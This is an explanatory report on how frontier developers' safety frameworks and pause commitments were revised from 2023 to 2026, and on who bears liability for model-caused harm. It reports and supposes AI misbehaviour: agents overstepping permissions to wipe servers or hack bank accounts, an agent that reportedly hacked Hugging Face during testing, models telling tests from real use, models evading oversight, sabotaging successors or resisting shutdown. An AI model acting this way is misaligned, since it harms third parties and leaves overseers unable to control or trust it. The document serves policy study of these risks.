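# How frontier AI developers' safety commitments have changed, and who is liable when their models cause harm

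## What safety frameworks promise and who can be held liable

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, a dozen of them have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to what it finds. Each company writes its own framework to prevent harm. If harm occurs anyway, courts, contracts and insurers determine who bears the loss. Organisations that use these models in their own products and offices had no part in writing the frameworks and can rarely check whether a developer follows its own.

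### From the White House pledges to a dozen frameworks

Seven companies pledged in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to test models before release, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and report capabilities publicly, but they named no test result that would stop a release. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks with such limits before a summit in France in early 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a framework.

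The practice began before Seoul. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Some signatories did not follow through. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai all signed in Seoul, but none of them is among the twelve.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to check how close its models come to them, and to explain how it chose them. "In the extreme", a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop until the required safeguards are in place. But the company sets the threshold itself, with outside input only "as appropriate",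 and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. The text also allows a company's approach to all eight numbered undertakings, including the fourth, which contains the promise to halt, to "evolve" if the company publishes its reasons. A signatory that softens its pause rule and explains why can therefore claim to comply with the letter of the commitments, though a critic can reply that a company that drops the rule no longer meets the outcome it was meant to secure. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breach.

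### The parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so the comparison comes from a supporter of them.

A framework starts from a list of risks, which for most developers includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that do AI research on their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk joins its main list only if it passes five tests, one of which is that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. An agent that deletes a company's customer database would fall far short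 of severe harm. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many lesser harms, but the thresholds and the pause rule do not apply to them. A few developers include a wider range of risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA) and insecure code (Cohere).

For each risk, nine of the twelve developers set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards once a model reaches it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that regulators and operators use in aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Magic do use numbers, but these are benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do rather than how likely harm is.

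Evaluations are the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. A half-hearted test can make a model seem safer than it is, so seven of the developers also commit to drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests in the policy's first year had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated what its models could do. Testing has since become harder because models are better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

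The frameworks include two kinds of safeguards. Eleven of the twelve include security measures, which protect model weights from theft. All twelve include deployment measures, which limit what people can do with a released model through filters on requests and replies, monitoring, and vetting of customers who want riskier functions.

The frameworks differ most in their rules for pausing. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six have both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's has neither.

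The last part, governance, covers who decides and who checks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision, so everyone involved answers to OpenAI. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let a separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, request external review of the company's risk reports. No standard external audits exist, and Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment of whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

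### One commitment in detail

Developers and researchers describe the core of a framework as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model can do X, the company will do Y. OpenAI's two-step rules on cybersecurity, in version 2 of its framework (April 2025), are among the clearest.

OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must have security controls in place. It must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before any large-scale use inside the company.

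A model reaches "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also does so if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's response is then to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

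That last condition is narrower than a ban, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified an adequate standard, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The framework also requires safeguards during development for Critical capabilities, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and said that this required stronger safeguards. On 5 November it released another model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high in severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Crossing the highest threshold has therefore led to restricted release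 rather than a ban on use.

Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, so the wording above is what the company promised in 2025. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

### The chain from developer to third party

Suppose a logistics firm gives its staff an AI agent built on a frontier developer's model. An employee asks the agent to repair a broken data feed, and the agent gets into an unrelated company's server and wipes its records. Four parties are involved: the developer; the firm as deployer (an organisation that uses another company's model in its own product or work); the employee as user; and the unrelated company as third party (someone harmed by a model without having a contract with its developer or deployer).

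| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, internal test results and, if it hosts the model, requests and replies | Which models it releases, to whom, and with what filters |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, data and logs, and whatever the developer publishes | The task, the agent's permissions, human checks, the choice of model |
| User | The request and the result | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer |
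| Third party | The damage | Very little before the event |

How closely a developer can monitor its model depends on how it supplies it. A developer that hosts the model can watch it in use. Anthropic's plans in 2024 included classifiers that analyse requests and replies in real time, with slower checks afterwards. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download loses most of that ability and cannot recall the model. The chain can also be longer than four links, since cloud providers, hosting platforms and firms that retrain the model for a special purpose may stand between developer and deployer. Bengio and colleagues report that these parties share little information with one another, which makes it hard to work out which risks are most likely. In the example, the logistics firm knows what permissions it gave the agent, and the developer may know that the model had behaved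 this way in testing, but each may lack the other's information.

### Ways to assign the loss

The wiped company would probably begin with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) examines how American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to developers. A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The wiped company could therefore sue the firm for giving the agent too much freedom, the developer for releasing it with poor safeguards, or both. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, which is one way published frameworks could come to count in a lawsuit. The claim is weakest on proof, because the plaintiff has to connect a developer's decisions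 to a model's behaviour and that behaviour to the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues also found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. It focuses more on the product and less on the maker's conduct, though American states differ on how far, and some of the rules closely resemble negligence. It is uncertain whether product liability applies to AI systems. In 2024, American courts appeared most often to hold that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one, but van der Merwe and colleagues thought there was a real possibility that some states would classify AI systems as products.

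Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, after weighing the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. Frontier development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts are slow to add new activities, and they usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. That limit might rule out strict liability for harm caused by a released model, but not for harm caused by one still in the developer's laboratory.

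Contracts move losses between the parties who sign them. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the developer's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, the logistics firm bears its own losses above that amount. The wiped company signed nothing, so the cap does not ordinarily limit its claim. With an indemnity, a developer that loses in court might recover the money from the firm, or the firm from the developer, depending on who gave the promise.

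Insurance pays up to a limit and subject to exclusions. The logistics firm's liability policy would apply if the firm is legally responsible, while a policy held by the company whose data was wiped, covering that data, could pay whether or not anybody was at fault.

Victims often go uncompensated. They may never learn that an AI model was involved. Claims can take years, and parties settle most viable ones before judgment. If the damage is spread thinly over many people, few will find it worth suing, and some harms, such as interference in an election, are hard to treat as injury or property damage. When losses are enormous, judges sometimes limit liability because they think it unfair, and no company can pay out more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law can supplement regulation but cannot replace it. A legislature can limit liability further with a safe harbour,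 a rule that protects a company if it meets stated conditions. Uncompensated losses fall on victims, or on the state when it pays for emergency response, medical care and repairs to public systems.

### Three kinds of harm

The wiped records could have more than one cause, and the case for making each party pay changes with the cause.

The first kind is a deployer's misuse or error. For example, the employee typed the wrong server address, or the firm gave the agent administrator rights that the job did not need. Deliberate abuse by a user also belongs here, although the developer may still be liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without careful testing or effective safeguards, and a criminal who uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Courts now tend to treat such misuse as breaking the chain of responsibility only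 if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and developers that publish warnings about misuse will find it hard to argue that they could not. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, and states may split over AI in the same way.

The second kind is a defect in the model, where the deployer set sensible limits and the agent went past them. In the corresponding case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The deployer may be unable to tell a defect from its own mistake, because the developer has the test results that would distinguish them.

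The third kind is harm done by a developer's own model during training or testing. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues gave a hypothetical example, a worm that a model writes during an evaluation and that escapes the test environment. OpenAI has since disclosed a real case, in which one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training. In such a case, no deployer has made a mistake and no customer has accepted any terms of use. A pause rule that governs only release would not prevent this harm either, and in December 2025 the frameworks of Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions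 for halting deployment but not development.

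## How the main frameworks were rewritten, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had each revised their frameworks before METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its framework on a different principle. The table shows the old and new rules on pausing, releasing and thresholds.

| Developer | Version | Date | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
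| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None | Pause training and release if the required safeguards are not ready for the next capability level |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Loosen safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" | May loosen them if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Pause commitment | Pause commitment stays |
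| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment, with the exception for rivals | No pause commitment; the strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Thresholds and reporting rules of version 3.0 | New thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons; new reporting rules |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | None | Release only if the risk left after safeguards is Medium or lower |
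| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Four risk levels; persuasion among the tracked risks | Models with High capability may ship with sufficient safeguards; persuasion no longer tracked; safeguards may change if a rival lacks them |
| OpenAI | Rewrite | Announced 18 August 2026 | Version 2 | No new text apparent by 18 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | September 2025 | Safety review before outside release | Review also before large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research; new threshold for manipulation |
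| Meta | 1 | February 2025 | None | No release at high risk; no further development at critical risk |
| xAI | First full version | August 2025 | Draft of February 2025 | Release only within set limits on benchmark scores |

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which was a set of safeguards. A model that gained a given dangerous ability needed the next, stricter set. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of the time. The release safeguards in ASL-3 dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic specified those two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

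If a model was about to reach the next level and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. The company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies published by the research centre GovAI).

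From the start, a footnote to the commitment contained a competitor-contingent clause, a term that lets a developer relax a safeguard, or not pause, depending on what rivals do. The 2023 clause was narrow, and said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, and if AI would help with the defence.

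Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0, in October 2024, so that it no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. The new version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that in that situation it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was therefore conditional in principle, although many readers took the pause commitment as binding. They also describe a continuing dispute over how firm that commitment was. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, has written of "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, while others argue that the promise was stronger than that phrase suggests.

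The two revisions of 2025 left the pause commitment in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release or even store a model in two situations. Either the model was far enough from the thresholds for ASL-2 to be adequate, or it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and tested the model again. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Stopgap measures could therefore satisfy the policy for a time without a full stop. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models that same month, so the pause commitment was never tested at the higher thresholds, for which the company had not yet defined safeguards.

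### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 and removed the pause language. Its main reason was that a developer that slowed down alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever others do separately from those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the industry list but does not commit to carrying it out alone. Some items on that list had previously been Anthropic's own commitments.

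Anthropic makes few unilateral commitments. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections, such as request filters and weight security, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could commit high-stakes sabotage because it has enough access to sensitive systems to tamper with how its successors are built or used, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals set out in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

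Security is the clearest example of what moved from one list to the other. The think tank RAND grades the protection of model weights, and its Security Level 4 would guard against theft by state-level adversaries. The old policy called this the ASL-4 security standard and required it for sufficiently dangerous models. Version 3.0 includes it only among the industry-wide recommendations.

Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts with a lower level and raises it only if other companies raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

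A new Anthropic model might reach a threshold at which the industry recommendations call for Security Level 4 before Anthropic has achieved it. Under the policy of May 2025, the company would have had to reach the standard, find an adequate stopgap, invoke the clause on rivals, or pause. Under version 3.0, it can continue if its competitors also lack that level of security and it is not clearly ahead, and its next public risk assessment should address the gap. If it is clearly ahead, the policy points towards the stronger standard, which could mean delaying the model. The policy is less clear about what happens if Anthropic cannot keep even its unilateral commitments, and Williams and Freund could not tell whether it would pause.

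Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a new promise about competitors that can only strengthen the company's safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a comparable cost. The policy puts its commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix, whereas the first version covered them in a footnote.

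#### What changed in the thresholds

The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher was one that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one, which Anthropic had earlier used as a measure for the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, the old policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 instead recommends a similar document, a "strong argument", to the industry.

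Anthropic also changed its list of risks, adding high-stakes sabotage, splitting chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, and removing radiological and nuclear risks. It dropped references to cyber operations, which the old policy had marked for active assessment but never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the new text and guessed that Anthropic now considers these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The old policy covered two levels beyond current abilities, whereas version 3.0 specifies safeguards only for the next level.

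#### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of disclosure. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months. It assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to continue developing and releasing them. It covers every publicly released model and any model used only internally that Anthropic judges to add significant risk. A system card, which developers usually publish with a new model, describes test results and safeguards but does not assess overall risk in this way.

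If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An independent reviewer must examine the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the published copy significantly redacted. A model is "highly capable" only if it can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots.

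The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. For example, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of completed and altered goals, the company set a goal in February 2026 to become as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. It removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October.

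#### Which version is current

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at least four times. The policy reached version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, and version 3.2 followed. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.4 appears to be the current text. It has the same structure as version 3.0, with industry recommendations, a Roadmap, Risk Reports and the appendix on competitors.

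Some revisions within that structure were substantive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and new rules on the dates that reports cover, redactions, governance and review. A quotation from version 3.0 may therefore be out of date even though the pause rule has not returned. For the latest versions, Anthropic's policy page links to a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change from the previous version, which is worth checking before relying on a particular clause.

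Anthropic has also delayed a model since it dropped the commitment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved pre-training (the first and longest phase of training) for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, after raising the safety and security standards it requires before that phase. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had acted to meet a higher standard, not in response to an incident. He called the delay of about six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

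### OpenAI: from four levels to two

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. The framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk and allowed the release of models rated Medium after safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability could therefore be released only if its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the later revision, summarizes the beta's Critical level as a point at which OpenAI should stop training.

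In version 2, of April 2025, OpenAI rates a model's capability and assesses its safeguards separately. A model that reaches High keeps that rating whatever its safeguards, but OpenAI may release it after finding that they "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI stressed in its change log that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. It also dropped the Low and Medium labels, saying they had played no part in its operations.

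The Safety Advisory Group now works from two reports. One covers what the model can do, and the other covers how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. No fixed level of remaining risk automatically rules out release.

#### What OpenAI stopped tracking

Version 2 has three tracked categories, the areas in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the beta's Critical threshold for persuasion, which was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief they would otherwise resist. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning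 and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group called research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It also split up an older category, model autonomy. Self-improvement became its own tracked category, while the other parts, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, joined the research categories. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. The research categories can still affect a release. For example, if a model with High or Critical abilities also shows it can undermine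 its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would hold regardless.

#### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this among the main changes. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this. It must also say publicly that it is lowering its requirements, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

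OpenAI's clause takes effect later than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, because a rival that is merely on track to cross a threshold does not trigger it. It also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it is reacting to. Even without invoking the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

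#### Has OpenAI published the rewrite?

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. When it announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, it already suspected that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It confirmed that rating on 1 September under the 2025 version, having published no update.

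No new version appears to have followed, so Version 2 seems to remain in force. Constantin reported in August that outside organisations would take part in the revision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explained the company's new procedures at length but did not present a revised Preparedness Framework.

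OpenAI's practice has moved beyond that text. In the summer it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of all such training, and of all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

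By November the company had added a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before moving to outside customers. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It was working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power, though it called these an aspiration for AI. It said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These measures extend to training, where version 2 imposes few requirements below the Critical level. But until OpenAI includes them in a new framework, they are written down only in company posts, which it can change without publishing a new version.

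### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers made smaller changes, or have had frameworks for less time. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended the safety reviews it conducted before outside release to cover large-scale internal use of models that could sharply accelerate AI research.

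In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged high risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model it judged critical. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework two months later when it wrote its own criteria for which risks to track. In August 2025, xAI replaced a draft with a full framework that made release depend on benchmark scores, including a limit on how often a model gives dishonest answers under pressure. Any of the three companies may have published a later version in 2026, so these rules need checking against their current pages.

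### Separate documents for regulators

While revising their voluntary frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second one for regulators. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. Anthropic had published its Frontier Compliance Framework by the time it released version 3.0 of its voluntary framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is dated 28 May 2026.

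OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of the safety and security framework that the European code requires. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it. The two documents differ in several respects.

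| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with the Californian and European rules |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control |
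| Highest level | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no separate rule to halt development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers some, with safeguards during development at Critical | Covers some, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Changes | A change log in the document | Reasons for material changes due within 30 days |

The regulatory document is broader in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters and brings back persuasion, now called harmful manipulation, although OpenAI has set no tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The top two cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

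The consequences of reaching those tiers differ. In place of the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development, the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until added safeguards reduce that risk enough. OpenAI may continue developing a model within those levels and use it internally. The company decides what is acceptable, as it does under its voluntary framework, but it must document its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

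OpenAI also agrees to send material updates of the Frontier Governance Framework to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes with its reasons, and it must reassess the whole document at least once a year.

Anthropic distinguishes similarly between its two documents. Williams and Freund describe the Frontier Compliance Framework as the text that meets the company's statutory obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's statements about models it uses only internally, such as the promise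 to cover the riskiest of them in Risk Reports, depend on the voluntary policy, which it has revised at least four times since February.

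## The view that developers were right to revise their commitments

Defenders of the revisions accept that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy binds the company less than earlier versions did. They say the old promise to pause was a mistake because keeping it while rivals carried on would have made the world less safe, and because it was distorting Anthropic's safety work before any model had triggered it. Anthropic made the first argument when it published version 3.0 in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made both in a personal defence the same day. He has a stake in the matter, since he helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

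### The collective action argument

Several companies build models of similar ability, so the danger to the public depends on what all of them do. Suppose the most careful company finds that a new model has reached a threshold and that the required safeguards are not ready. It pauses while its rivals continue, and within months one of them releases an equally capable model with weaker protections. The company that paused gradually loses customers and staff. Without a frontier model, it can no longer study the most dangerous systems directly, and governments have less reason to listen to it. The public faces the same dangerous abilities as it would have without the pause, but now the least careful companies supply them and determine how fast development proceeds.

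The argument assumes that rivals are close behind and will not follow the example. On the first point, the leading American companies are close together, and Dario Amodei has written that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Karnofsky rejects the popular comparison of AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios made in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each player gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced, so everybody would welcome an agreement to stop if they could trust it. Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the frontier would not welcome one, and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He did not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

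Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem. In 2023 it expected that some later safeguards would be too hard for one company to build alone, and it hoped that by then governments would see the danger and coordinate. Anthropic gave three reasons why this had not worked:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
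- **Politics.** The US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction there.
- **Cost.** RAND describes its highest security standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

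### How the old rules distorted safety work

Karnofsky's second argument is about how the old rules affected people inside the company. He credits the rules with one clear success, making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons. This target was difficult but achievable, and reaching it took work from many teams with other priorities. He believes the company would not have managed it without a public requirement.

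The security requirement had mixed results. Some staff thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the model weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. Anthropic put great effort into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes weights harder to steal. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention from duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

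Karnofsky thinks the next level, ASL-4, which required protection against state-backed thieves, would have done real damage. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement came late.

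The rule also put pressure on Anthropic's testing, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would force the company to stop or slow down, which would seriously harm it. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

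This is one insider's account, and a critic could use it too. If the prospect of a pause can distort a company's judgement of its own models, so can the prospect of lost sales, and version 3.0 still leaves that judgement to the company. Karnofsky's remedy is to set ambitious but achievable goals, as the Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to do. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

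### Reports and reviewers in place of a tripwire

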